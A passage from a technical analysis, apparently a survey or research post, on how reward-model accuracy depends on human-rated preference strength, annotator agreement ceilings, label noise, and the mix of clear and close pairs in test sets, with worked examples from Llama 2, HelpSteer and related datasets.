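### Strength ratings without a breakdown

MultiPref would suit a per-level analysis even better in one respect, because it keeps four separate annotations for each pair. *ResponseRank* describes the dataset as having 5,323 prompts and 10,461 different responses, with annotations from 227 crowdworkers. The researchers trained reward models on 30 random splits into training and test data, so their results are unusually stable. However, their main results give only average test accuracy, without separate figures for "clear" and "slight" preferences.

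Producing those figures would require deciding what counts as a clear pair. Of four annotators, two may clearly prefer one response, one may slightly prefer it, and one may slightly prefer the other. HelpSteer2-Preference resolves such cases by averaging. Counting each annotator's judgment as a separate test case, with its own stated strength, would retain the disagreement and come closer to Llama 2's table. But when annotators disagreed on a pair, any reward model would then be marked wrong on some of their judgments, whichever response it scored higher.

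*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) compares the distribution of strength ratings in HelpSteer3 and HelpSteer2-Preference. HelpSteer3's annotators also had to justify each preference in a sentence or two, starting with a statement such as "Response 1 is slightly better than Response 2". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* measured agreement among HelpSteer3's annotators and trained language models directly on the strength ratings. It used an existing reward model to judge their responses, so its main results concern the language models rather than the reward model's accuracy on close pairs.

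*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a study of chatbots with memory, went furthest in avoiding close pairs. It collected 821 usable judgments from 87 participants. After finding that participants often failed to repeat their slight preferences, it tested models only on pairs rated "much better". This gives cleaner labels but rules out the comparison Llama 2 made between strong and weak preferences. The resulting accuracy applies only to the strongest preferences and shouldn't be compared with another model's average over all levels.

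### When a model supplies the strength

Some studies sort pairs by a preference strength that comes from a model instead of from people. They also find that accuracy rises with strength, but this doesn't show whether it rises with the strength people rate. In *CAMEL* (2026), a language model compares two responses and answers A or B. The researchers measured its confidence as the absolute value of the log ratio of the probabilities it gave the two answers. On the training comparisons, accuracy rose sharply with this confidence.

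A well-calibrated model would produce that result on almost any data. If its probabilities are right, a confidence of c corresponds to an accuracy of sigmoid(c), which is 62% for c = 0.5 and 95% for c = 3. This would hold even if human annotators had rated every pair "much better". The slope in *CAMEL* is useful evidence that the model is less confident on pairs it is more likely to get wrong, but it doesn't establish that those are the pairs people find close.

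*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used a measure of preference strength that depends less on any single model. The researchers trained ten reward models on the same preference data in different random orders. They defined each pair's preference strength as the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, averaged across the ten models. The original labels agreed with GPT-4's labels more often when the preference strength was greater.

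An annotator's weakest rating means that the two responses are nearly equal, but the lowest average gaps can be strongly negative, which means that the ten models, on average, score the rejected response higher. One example in the study has an average gap of −5.86 and a standard deviation of only 0.75, so the models' scores consistently contradict the human label. The better response in such a pair may be clear to a careful reader, and the annotator may have made a mistake. A pair with a gap near zero is closer to one that an annotator would rate "slightly better".

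The result is somewhat independent of the ten models because GPT-4 wasn't one of them. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, for instance toward longer answers, and would then agree on many pairs for reasons that people wouldn't accept. Neither this study nor *CAMEL* can replace a measurement of accuracy by human-rated strength.

Scores that people give to single responses are a closer substitute, but they lose information too. Wang and colleagues found that in 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score, the annotators' combined preference still favoured one response. Measuring strength by the difference in scores would treat all these pairs as ties.

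The table below compares the datasets that have human ratings of preference strength or confidence. A dash means that the study's main results give no accuracy for that level. Only Llama 2 has an accuracy figure at both ends of its scale.

| Dataset | Scale | Annotators per pair | Reward model | Accuracy at top level | Accuracy at bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, helpfulness | four levels | one | Meta's helpfulness model | 80.7% | 54.7% |
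| Llama 2, safety | four levels | one | Meta's safety model | 94.3% | 55.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | three levels | three to five | model by Afsharrad and colleagues | — (at most about 7% reversed) | — |
| HelpSteer3 | three levels | several | model by Afsharrad and colleagues | — | — |
| MultiPref | clear or slight | four | models in *ResponseRank* | — | — |
| OpenAI's Reddit summaries | nine-point confidence | mostly one | models by Stiennon and colleagues | — | — |
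| Chatbots with memory | much better, slightly better or about the same | one | models in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | only level tested | not tested |

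## Does accuracy fall because the labels are noisy or because the model errs?

When a reward model scores the rejected response higher, the model may have misjudged the pair, or the annotator may have made a choice that most other people would reverse. Both cases lower the measured accuracy. Telling them apart also requires knowing how often people agree about the same pairs.

### The highest accuracy a model can reach

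If a very large number of annotators judged one comparison pair, a share p, at least one half, would prefer the majority response. The label in the test set is the choice of one annotator, picked in effect at random from that crowd. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this as an assumption that most reward model researchers make without noticing, and examines how well real annotators satisfy it.

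A reward model matches the label with probability p if it scores the majority response higher, and with probability 1 − p if it scores the other response higher. Since 1 − p is never larger than p, no model's expected accuracy on such pairs can exceed p, and the accuracy ceiling of a whole test set is the average of p over its pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example of each extreme, with one pair of summaries that split annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they were unanimous. If half the pairs in a test set were evenly split and half were unanimous, the ceiling would be 75%.

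With one label per pair, nobody can observe p, but a second label helps. Two annotators agree if both prefer the majority response or both prefer the other one, so their agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)².

*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) assumes that there is a hidden correct label, not that annotators have divided preferences, and notes that two annotators disagree only when exactly one of them gets the label wrong. This leads to the same formula, but 1 − p is now the annotators' error rate instead of the share who dissent.

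In practice p varies between pairs. Write d = 2p − 1 for the majority's lead, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous vote. Then

ceiling = (1 + mean of d) / 2, and A = (1 + mean of d²) / 2.

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least A. The mean of d also can't exceed the square root of the mean of d², because a variance is never negative. Together these give

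A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, like Gooding and Mansoor's two examples, and highest when all pairs have the same p. Meta published no agreement rates by level, but suppose two annotators agree on 60% of the "slightly better" pairs in Llama 2's helpfulness test set. The ceiling for those pairs would then be between 60% and 72.4%.

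All this assumes that annotators judge independently. If two annotators read the responses in the same order and both tend to prefer the one they read last, they agree more often than they would based on content alone, and the estimated accuracy ceiling is too high for a model that isn't given the order.

A low agreement rate also doesn't prove that the responses are close. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that correct labelling depends on both the annotator's ability and the difference between the responses. Two annotators who are each wrong 10% of the time agree on 82% of pairs. If a careless annotator who is wrong 40% of the time replaces one of them, agreement on the same pairs drops to 58%.

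### One accuracy figure, several explanations

Llama 2's helpfulness model matched 60.9% of the labels on "slightly better" pairs. Keep the assumed agreement rate of 60%, and suppose that every pair has p = 0.724. If the model sides with the majority on a share q of the pairs, its accuracy is a = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), so

q = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.609 − 0.276) / 0.448 ≈ 0.74.

The model would be wrong about the majority preference on roughly 26% of pairs. Its accuracy is 39.1 points below a perfect score, of which 27.6 would come from the ceiling and 11.5 from the model's mistakes. The mistakes would lower accuracy by less than 26 points because a wrong ranking still matches the label when the annotator held the minority view.

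But the same 60% agreement could also arise if 20% of pairs were unanimous and 80% evenly split. The ceiling would then be 60%, and the model's accuracy is only 0.9 points above that, well within sampling error. The model would then be correctly ranking every pair that has a majority preference. So even when the agreement rate is known, the model's error rate could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter.

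One can go further and suppose that the helpfulness model was perfect at all four levels and that the pairs within each level were alike. Its accuracy would then equal p, and the Bradley-Terry model would give the true reward gap as log(p / (1 − p)):

| Strength level | Accuracy | Implied reward gap | Implied agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 69% |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 56% |
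| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 52% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 50% |

The gaps shrink in the expected order, so the accuracy curve doesn't rule out a perfect model. The last column is easier to doubt, because if the model were perfect, two annotators would have to disagree on nearly a third of the pairs that one of them had called significantly better, which seems high. If Meta had measured agreement above 80.7% on those pairs, that would rule out a perfect model, because the accuracy ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate.

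A reward model's own score gaps don't help much in telling noisy labels from model error. A perfect Bradley-Terry model would give nearly equal scores to two responses that divide people evenly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested reward models based on Llama 3 8B on 500 held-out examples from each dataset and found that score gaps were about as large where annotators diverged as where they agreed, even for models trained on every annotator's label. Such a model may still pick the majority response each time, but its score gaps don't show which pairs are contested.

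### How often people agree

The most useful agreement rates come from OpenAI's work on summaries, where Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers on the project agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. By the formula above, the ceiling is between 65% and 77.4% for the hard comparisons and between 80% and 88.7% for the easy ones. So the ceiling very probably falls as pairs get harder, although the comparisons were grouped by kind, not by rated strength.

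The researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. Some of that agreement may be politeness, but the high rate suggests that much of the disagreement came from one reader missing something rather than from settled differences in taste.

One published example shows how a pair can divide annotators. In a Reddit post, a bride-to-be worries that shopping for a wedding dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. In one summary, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite wrote. The other mentions only the fear of crying and giving offence, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. An annotator who cares most about accuracy could strongly prefer the second and still be in the minority.

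The accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness model falls by 19.8 points from "significantly better" pairs to "slightly better" pairs. The next table shows how much of that fall would come from a lower ceiling and how much from a larger shortfall below the ceiling, under different agreement rates. All the rates are assumptions, and the table also assumes that pairs within a level are alike. The middle row uses the agreement rates of OpenAI's researchers.

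| Assumed agreement, "significantly" and "slightly better" | Ceilings | Fall in the ceiling | Growth in the model's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 60% | 91.8% and 72.4% | 19.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 80% and 65% | 88.7% and 77.4% | 11.3 points | 8.5 points |
| 75% and 70% | 85.4% and 81.6% | 3.7 points | 16.1 points |

Changing each agreement rate by five points is enough to change the conclusion from "nearly all noise" to "slightly more noise than error". The middle row is the most defensible of the three, but OpenAI's researchers were judging summaries, and Meta's annotators may have agreed more or less often about chat responses.

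Other studies compare a reward model directly with people on the same pairs. On news summaries, OpenAI's larger reward model matched 66.5% of the labels, and annotators agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The model may still have had room to improve, because the human agreement rate is normally lower than the ceiling, which is the accuracy of a model that always sides with the majority. Two annotators disagree whenever just one of them departs from the majority. With 66.9% agreement, the ceiling could be as high as 79.1%. If all pairs are alike, a model whose accuracy equals the human agreement rate has q = p, which means that it sides with the majority as often as one ordinary annotator does.

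*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can be misread in the same way. Its reward model predicted 72.8% of participants' "much better" choices, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which participants repeated those choices three days later. If a repeated choice counts as a second independent label, a 73.9% repeat rate allows an accuracy ceiling of up to 84.6%. Some of the choices that participants didn't repeat were probably switches to "about the same", so the ceiling for a forced choice may be higher. The model was also right on 88.8% of the quarter of pairs on which it was most confident and about 67% of the rest, so some choices are evidently much more predictable than others even within a single strength level.

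The largest set of agreement rates by strength is less informative than it seems. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reported 96.35% agreement with a held-out annotator in HelpSteer3 when the other ratings were weak, and 100% when they were stronger. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA had filtered these ratings by the same rules as in HelpSteer2-Preference, so one annotator can oppose the other two only if all three answered "slightly better", which by itself guarantees 100% agreement at the higher strengths.

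The published counts fit this explanation exactly. The check used 7,165 votes from 2,467 pairs. A vote counts only if the remaining annotators agree, so a unanimous pair supplies three votes and a pair split two to one supplies only the dissenter's. The sample must therefore contain 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split pairs. The weakest group contains 3,236 votes, and 3.65% of them, also 118, are dissenting. All the split pairs have averages that round to zero, and NVIDIA excludes pairs with such averages when it trains reward models. The data therefore can't show how agreement varies with strength in unfiltered ratings.

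### Can the ratings be trusted as groups?

An accuracy breakdown also assumes that pairs with the same rating belong together. Researchers usually check this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with what would occur if their ratings were paired at random:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. When two responses each win half the time, chance agreement is 50% and κ = 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 60% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.20.

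Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2-Preference with a weighted kappa, which counts each disagreement as the square of its distance on the scale from −3 to 3. Ratings of −3 and 3 contribute 36, and ratings of −1 and 1 contribute 4. The raw ratings had a kappa of 0.489. If annotators used all six ratings equally often, the squared difference between two random ratings would average 9.3. A kappa of 0.489 would reduce that to 4.8, a typical difference of about 2.2 points. "Slightly better" and "much better" are only two points apart, so a single annotator's rating is a rough guide to how strongly other people would feel.

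This kappa can't be converted into an agreement rate, because it combines the direction of a preference with its strength. It treats ratings of 1 and 3 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and −1, though the annotators prefer different responses only in the second case.

Kappa rose to 0.843 when Wang and colleagues kept the three closest ratings and dropped pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 when they also dropped pairs that averaged zero. For HelpSteer3 it is 0.890. *Semi-Automatic Acquisition of Domain-Specific Translation Lexicons* cites a rule of thumb, from an earlier paper by Carletta, that kappa above 0.8 indicates good replicability. But a filter that removes disagreement will raise kappa whatever the quality of the ratings. Suppose five annotators answer "slightly better" about every pair and choose the response by flipping a coin. At least three of the five will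 always match, so keeping three that match gives a kappa of 1 even though the labels are random.

Such filters can also remove real differences of opinion. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), which includes a filter based on each annotator's average kappa with the others, found that removing suspected spammers distorts the distribution of labels. For a dataset like Llama 2's, which has one unfiltered rating per pair, 0.489 is the more relevant of NVIDIA's figures.

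Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is far more common than the other. This happened in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023), where annotators agreed on 95% of cases on average but kappa indicated only moderate agreement. Preference labels mostly avoid this problem because either response may win. It would return if someone listed the chosen response first in every pair and then computed kappa.

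Groups of annotators can also differ in what they mean by a rating. In HelpSteer3, annotators from Scale AI most often called a response "better", while those from a second contractor, Translated, gave hedged ratings more often. NVIDIA's researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to avoid hedging, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Either way, "slightly better" could mean different things in the two contractors' data. *ResponseRank* compares stated strengths only within each annotator's ratings for this kind of reason, and still calls stated strengths inherently noisy.

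Whereas a plain preference label can only be right or reversed, a strength rating can be wrong by degrees, as Afsharrad and colleagues point out. Misplaced ratings flatten the accuracy curve. Imagine a dataset with equal numbers of clear and close pairs, defined by the average rating of many annotators, on which a reward model has accuracies of 90% and 55%. If annotators put 20% of each group in the wrong level, the measured accuracies are

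0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83% and 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 90 = 62%.

The gap shrinks from 35 points to 21. In general, if a share m of each group is misplaced, the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2m.

### When the label and the strength come from one person

That example treats the misplaced ratings as unrelated to the labels. In Llama 2's data, the same annotator chose the response and rated the strength of the preference, presumably from a single impression. An annotator who misreads a pair and prefers the worse response usually prefers it by a small margin, and so reports a slight preference. Wrong labels are therefore more common at the bottom of the scale than at the top.

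A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Assume that all pairs are identical, with 70% of people preferring the same response. Each annotator's impression of the difference is the true reward gap plus a random error, drawn from the logistic distribution so that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. The sign of the impression decides the label and its size decides the strength rating. Now sort the pairs into four equal groups by that rating and test a perfect reward model:

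| Group by the annotator's own rating | Accuracy of a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Strongest quarter | 81.9% |
| Second quarter | 75.5% |
| Third quarter | 66.7% |
| Weakest quarter | 55.9% |

In this example, all pairs are equally hard and the model makes no mistakes, yet accuracy still falls by 26 points, the same drop as for Llama 2's helpfulness model. Real pairs do differ in difficulty, so the example doesn't show that Meta's curve is entirely an artifact. But because Meta had one annotator per pair, some of the curve's slope must come from this selection effect, though the published figures don't show how much.

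The effect also makes the bounds on the ceiling invalid for a single level. In the strongest quarter, a second annotator would agree with the label only 62.8% of the time, so the formula would put the ceiling at no more than 75.3%, but the actual ceiling is 81.9%. The labels in that quarter are not random draws from the crowd, because the annotator's own error helped determine which pairs went there. The earlier estimates for Llama 2's separate levels are subject to the same problem.

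The same is true of agreement rates that researchers group by the first annotator's rating. In the calculation, the second annotator agrees with the label 10 points more often in the strongest quarter than in the weakest. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their strong choices more often than their slight ones, and part of that difference may have the same cause.

Grouping pairs by one annotator's rating and using another annotator's choice as the label fixes this. With identical pairs, accuracy would then be 70% in every group, so any slope in real data would reflect differences between pairs. The held-out check on HelpSteer3 uses this design, but NVIDIA's filter had already made the three ratings depend on each other. MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, would be a better dataset for this test.

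### Tests that separate noise from error

The most direct test uses repeated labels. If each pair in the test set has several independent labels, researchers can score a model against the majority vote and see how many of its apparent errors disappear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) did this for language models that classify texts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.08 higher on average when the models were compared with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, so some of their disagreement with individual coders came from noise in the coders' labels.

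Majority votes can also narrow the range of possible ceilings on model accuracy. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. If the researchers are treated as annotators from the same pool, the 72% figure alone puts the ceiling between 72% and 83.2%. At the lower end, annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, and a vote among three wouldn't raise agreement at all. At the upper end, every pair splits annotators in the same proportion, and the vote would raise agreement to 78.2%. The measured 77% is much closer to the figure for the upper end.

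More precisely, the agreement between a three-person vote and a fourth person is

1/2 + (3 × mean of d² − mean of d⁴) / 4.

If the mean of d² is 0.44, then 77% agreement implies a mean d⁴ of 0.24. By Hölder's inequality, the mean of d is then at least √(0.44³ / 0.24), or about 0.60, so the ceiling is between roughly 80% and 83%. Changing the 77% by one percentage point would move the lower end of that range by two or three points, but researchers can still learn far more from three votes per pair than from two.

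The ceiling and the labels used to score the model should come from different people, because otherwise the ceiling would fit the noise in those labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits the annotators of each example into two groups, estimates the ceiling from one, and scores the model against the other. Under this procedure, a score clearly above the ceiling is a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked, or that the two measurements don't match, and never evidence of superhuman performance.

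Expert review works with fewer labels. Reviewers take pairs on which the reward model disagreed with the label and judge them again without seeing the original choice. The competing explanations of Llama 2's 60.9% accuracy predict different results. If the model was perfect, careful reviewers should side with it on every such pair that has a majority preference. If all pairs have p = 0.724 and the model matches the majority on 74% of them, reviewers who recover the majority preference should side with the model on about 53% of the disagreements and with the label on the other 47%. Reviewers should also judge some pairs on which the model agreed with the label, because under the second explanation the model and the annotator would both go against the majority on about 7% of all pairs, and accuracy counts those as correct.

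*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) includes a small review of 50 comparisons from the public benchmark RewardBench, chosen from those that the paper's ten best models most often got wrong. Three senior doctoral students in language processing judged each comparison, and their majority vote matched the benchmark's label in 98% of cases, so almost all of these failures were model errors. With 50 pairs, the true figure could be as low as 90%, which would hardly change the conclusion. The result can't be carried over to Llama 2's close pairs, because RewardBench's labels, unlike Llama 2's, are not quick choices by single annotators between two similar chat responses. It does show that experts can agree on the answer to a pair that the best reward models get wrong.

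The easiest test is to run a stronger model on pairs with the same rated preference strength. Apart from sampling error, the labels must allow at least the accuracy that the stronger model reaches, so the gap between the two models must be the weaker model's error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a general-purpose reward model called Skywork was right on at most 58.8% of the 291 "much better" pairs, barely above the 55.0% from always choosing the response written without the user's stored memories. A specialised model reached 72.8% on the same pairs, so at least 14 points of Skywork's shortfall came from its own errors rather than label noise.

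A stronger model can also be used to check the labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* did this with GPT-4, which agreed with the original labels least often where ten reward models on average contradicted them, as expected if many of those labels were wrong. But both uses of a stronger model can mislead when the models share a weakness. If a better model fails to improve on 54.7% accuracy, the labels may be close to random, or the models may all be failing to detect something that annotators can see. Only more human judgments of the same pairs can settle which explanation is right.

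## How much of the headline accuracy comes from the mix of pairs?

The same reward model has a lower headline accuracy on a test set with more close pairs, whether label noise or model error lowers its accuracy on those pairs. The size of the effect depends on the mix, which is the share of test pairs at each strength level.

### The headline as a weighted sum

Write s for the share of pairs in a level and a for the model's accuracy on them. A level that holds 30% of the pairs, ranked with 60% accuracy, contributes 0.3 × 60 = 18 points to the headline. Adding up all the levels gives

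headline accuracy = Σ s_k a_k,

where k runs over the levels. This is exact whenever the headline counts every pair once. The next table applies it to the four accuracies of Llama 2's helpfulness model on its own test set (80.7%, 67.5%, 60.9% and 54.7%). Only the mix changes from row to row, and all the mixes are invented.

| Mix, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure" | Headline accuracy |
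|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 80.7% |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 70.2% |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 66.0% |
| 10 / 20 / 30 / 40 | 61.7% |
| 0 / 0 / 0 / 100 | 54.7% |

Changing only the mix of pairs could move the headline accuracy anywhere from 54.7% to 80.7%. The extremes are unrealistic, but mixes of 40/30/20/10 and 10/20/30/40 are both believable, and their headline accuracies differ by 8.5 points. That is more than the published 7.0-point gap between the helpfulness model and the mismatched safety model on this test set.

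### A check on Llama 2's safety data

Llama 2 doesn't come with published shares for the strength levels, but Meta did publish shares for another way of dividing its safety data. The chosen response was safe and the rejected one unsafe in 18% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and both were unsafe in 35%. (Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.) The safety model's accuracies in these categories were 94.3%, 56.9% and 59.9%, so the formula gives

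0.18 × 94.3 + 0.47 × 56.9 + 0.35 × 59.9 = 64.7%.

Touvron and colleagues report 64.5%, 0.2 points below the calculated average. They also trained a version without an extra loss term that teaches the model to recognise unsafe responses. Its accuracies were 93.0%, 56.0% and 59.5%, which give a weighted average of 63.9%, again 0.2 points above the reported 63.7%. Rounding in the shares could explain both gaps, because lowering the first share from 18% to 17.5% reproduces both reported averages. The shares also describe the whole dataset, and those in the test set may have differed slightly.

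These categories describe the safety of the responses, not how strongly one was preferred. The 94.3% happens to equal the model's accuracy on "significantly better" pairs, but two safe responses can also differ greatly in quality. The example still shows how much one kind of pair can raise the headline accuracy. The model's calculated accuracy is 14.7 points above chance, and 8.0 of those points come from the 18% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Its accuracy on the rest of the data is about 58%.

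### Working backwards from the average

Even without the shares, the averages rule out many mixes. Suppose that a fraction s of the safety test set is rated "significantly better". The average is lowest if all the other pairs are in the bottom level, where the safety model's accuracy is 55.3%. The reported average can't be below that minimum, so

94.3s + 55.3(1 − s) ≤ 64.5, which gives s ≤ 23.6%.

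A similar calculation gives the minimum share of close pairs. The safety model is at least 76.3% accurate on pairs in the top two levels and at least 55.3% accurate on the rest, so an average of 64.5% requires at least 56% of the pairs to be in the two lowest levels. Its headline accuracy therefore mainly reflects its accuracy on close pairs. The limits are looser for the helpfulness test set, where at most 33% of the pairs are rated "significantly better" and at least 34% are in the two lowest levels.

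Solving for all four shares would take three more equations, since the shares add up to 100%. The helpfulness test set seems to offer five, one from each model's four accuracies and average. Meta published these figures for the two final reward models and for three versions of the helpfulness model trained with different margins. (A margin is a term added to the loss that requires larger score gaps for stronger preferences.)

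But solving the equations gives impossible shares. The two final models and the version without a margin imply shares of 33%, −3%, 6% and 64%. Using the small-margin version instead of the one without a margin changes these to 84%, −150%, 93% and 73%. The solution is unreliable because the models' accuracies fall in almost the same pattern, which makes their equations nearly identical. For all four helpfulness models, accuracies at the top three levels exceed accuracy at the lowest by amounts in a ratio of roughly 4 or 5 to 2 to 1. The equations differ by little more than the rounding of the published figures to one decimal place, and solving them greatly magnifies the rounding errors. Publishing the number of pairs at each of the four levels would have given the shares directly.

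### One score, two test sets, two models

A single headline accuracy can't be divided into a part that comes from the mix and a part that comes from the model, because each preference level contributes its share of the pairs multiplied by the model's accuracy on them. A rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and height for the same reason. One can calculate how much a score would change under another mix, as in the table above, or divide the difference between two scores into those parts.

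The mix of pairs may explain all or very little of the difference between one reward model's scores on two test sets. Llama 2's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on the Stanford dataset of forum preferences. If its accuracy at each preference level stayed the same as on Meta's pairs, a mix of 50/25/15/10, from the strongest preferences to the weakest, would give 71.8%. Anthropic's set might therefore just have a larger share of clear preferences. Reaching 80.0% would require about 95% of the pairs to be "significantly better", so the forum pairs are probably easier for some other reason as well.

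Two reward models tested on the same pairs share one mix, and the gap between them is

gap = Σ s_k (a_k − b_k),

where a and b are their accuracies at each level. If the models are equally accurate at every level, the gap is zero under any mix. If one is better at every level, it leads under any mix. The mix still determines the size of the lead, because it sets the weight of each level. Llama 2's helpfulness model would beat the safety model by 11.1 points under the 40/30/20/10 mix and by 6.7 under 10/20/30/40.

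The mix can also determine which of two models scores higher overall when each is ahead at some levels. Meta's large-margin version beat the small-margin one by 0.3 points on "significantly better" pairs, 0.2 on "better" and 0.1 on "slightly better", but was 0.7 points behind on the lowest level. Its average was lower, at 62.9% against 63.0%. By the formula, the large-margin version scores higher on any test set with fewer than 12.5% of its pairs at the lowest level, and lower if that share is above 30%. Between those values, the result depends on how the remaining pairs are split among the other three levels. The differences are small enough to be noise, so the example doesn't show which margin is better, only that a ranking by headline accuracy can depend on how many near-ties the test set contains.

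### Dividing a difference into two parts

Demographers met this problem long before reward models existed. A town with many old people can have a high death rate even if it is a healthy place to live. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, retell an early example from the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard. In his data, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870. At the death rates of Danish men of the same ages, he would have expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where mortality was higher. Using separate death rates for Copenhagen, the towns and the countryside raised the expected number to 392, which made the doctors look relatively healthy.

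In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide such differences. Suppose that model A has accuracies a_k on a test set with shares s_k, and model B has accuracies b_k on a test set with shares t_k. Then the difference between their headline accuracies is

Σ (s_k − t_k)(a_k + b_k) / 2 + Σ (a_k − b_k)(s_k + t_k) / 2.

The first sum is the part of the difference due to the mix, weighted by each level's average accuracy. The second is the part due to accuracy within the levels, weighted by the average of the two mixes. The cross terms cancel, so the two parts always add up to the full difference.

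Here is an invented example with two levels, in which the better model has the lower headline:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clear pairs | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy on clear pairs | 90% | 85% |
| Accuracy on close pairs | 60% | 55% |
| Headline accuracy | 66% | 79% |

Model A is five points more accurate than the other model on both clear and close pairs, but its headline accuracy is 13 points lower. The difference in the mix of pairs contributes (0.2 − 0.8) × 87.5 + (0.8 − 0.2) × 57.5 = −18 points, and the difference in accuracy at each level contributes 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = +5 points. A leaderboard that used each developer's own figure would rank the two models in the wrong order.

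Something similar happened within Llama 2, where the helpfulness model had almost the same headline accuracy on the safety set (62.8%) as on the helpfulness set (63.2%). The model was 9.2, 5.7 and 2.9 points more accurate on the safety pairs at the three strongest preference levels, and only 0.2 points less accurate at the weakest, so the safety set must have had a less favourable mix of pairs.

Kitagawa's formula normally needs the share of pairs at each level, but here the two averages restrict those shares enough to give a useful answer. Across all the mixes that reproduce both averages, the per-level part favours the safety set by 2.4 to 3.2 points. The total is −0.4 points, so the mix part must favour the helpfulness set by 2.8 to 3.6 points, and the two parts almost cancel in the headline accuracy. These ranges ignore sampling error, and they treat "better" safety pairs and "better"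 helpfulness pairs as the same level, although the annotators followed different guidelines for the two sets.

The division also depends on the mix chosen as the standard. Weighting the per-level differences by the safety set's mix alone gives 2.0 to 2.6 points, and the helpfulness set's mix gives 2.9 to 3.9. Kitagawa's average falls between the two. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a second version of her method that reports the interaction between mix and rates as a separate component. They also point out that the method needs only each group's shares and rates, not the individual records. A company could therefore publish enough for outsiders to do the calculation while keeping its prompts and responses private.

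### A better policy makes a harder test

The mix also changes within one project. Touvron and colleagues report that as Llama 2's policy improved from batch to batch, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share rated "significantly better" fell.

Suppose a team tests one unchanged reward model on each week's new pairs, and the mix, from strongest to weakest preference, shifts from 40/30/20/10 percent to 10/20/30/40. With the accuracies of Llama 2's helpfulness model, headline accuracy would fall from 70.2% to 61.7%, and the team might conclude that its reward model was getting worse. If the model had instead gained 8.5 points at every preference level over the same weeks, headline accuracy would have stayed the same.

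Real deterioration can happen at the same time if the policy starts to write in ways that weren't in the reward model's training data. For Llama 2, Meta also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, so a "slightly better" pair from the last batch may be harder than one from the first. Accuracy by level in each batch would show how much of a fall came from the mix, but it wouldn't separate the effect of new response styles from that of harder prompts.

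Meta's pooled test sets keep the mix of pairs fixed, but they take the same number of examples from every batch, which gives the early weeks far more weight than they have in the data. The first seven batches contain 20% of Meta's comparison pairs but supply half of the held-out examples. Early batches had more clear preferences, so the test sets were probably easier than the full dataset, and easier by a wider margin than the pairs the latest policy was producing.

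Razin and colleagues define accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs, so it depends on the mix. They warn that accuracy on a fixed benchmark may be misleading if its prompts or responses differ substantially from those the policy meets and produces in training. One such difference is the share of clear pairs. A reward model with 70% accuracy on a benchmark full of clear pairs may be right much less often about two responses from the same well-trained policy.

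### What happens when close pairs disappear

Removing close pairs from a test set raises the headline without any change to the model. If the removed pairs make up a share t of the test set and the model's accuracy on them is b, the new headline is

(old headline − t × b) / (1 − t).

Under the 10/20/30/40 mix, dropping the lowest level raises the accuracy of Llama 2's helpfulness model from 61.7% to 66.4%. Keeping only the top two levels, as Meta later did with the training data for Llama 3's reward models, would raise it to 71.9%.

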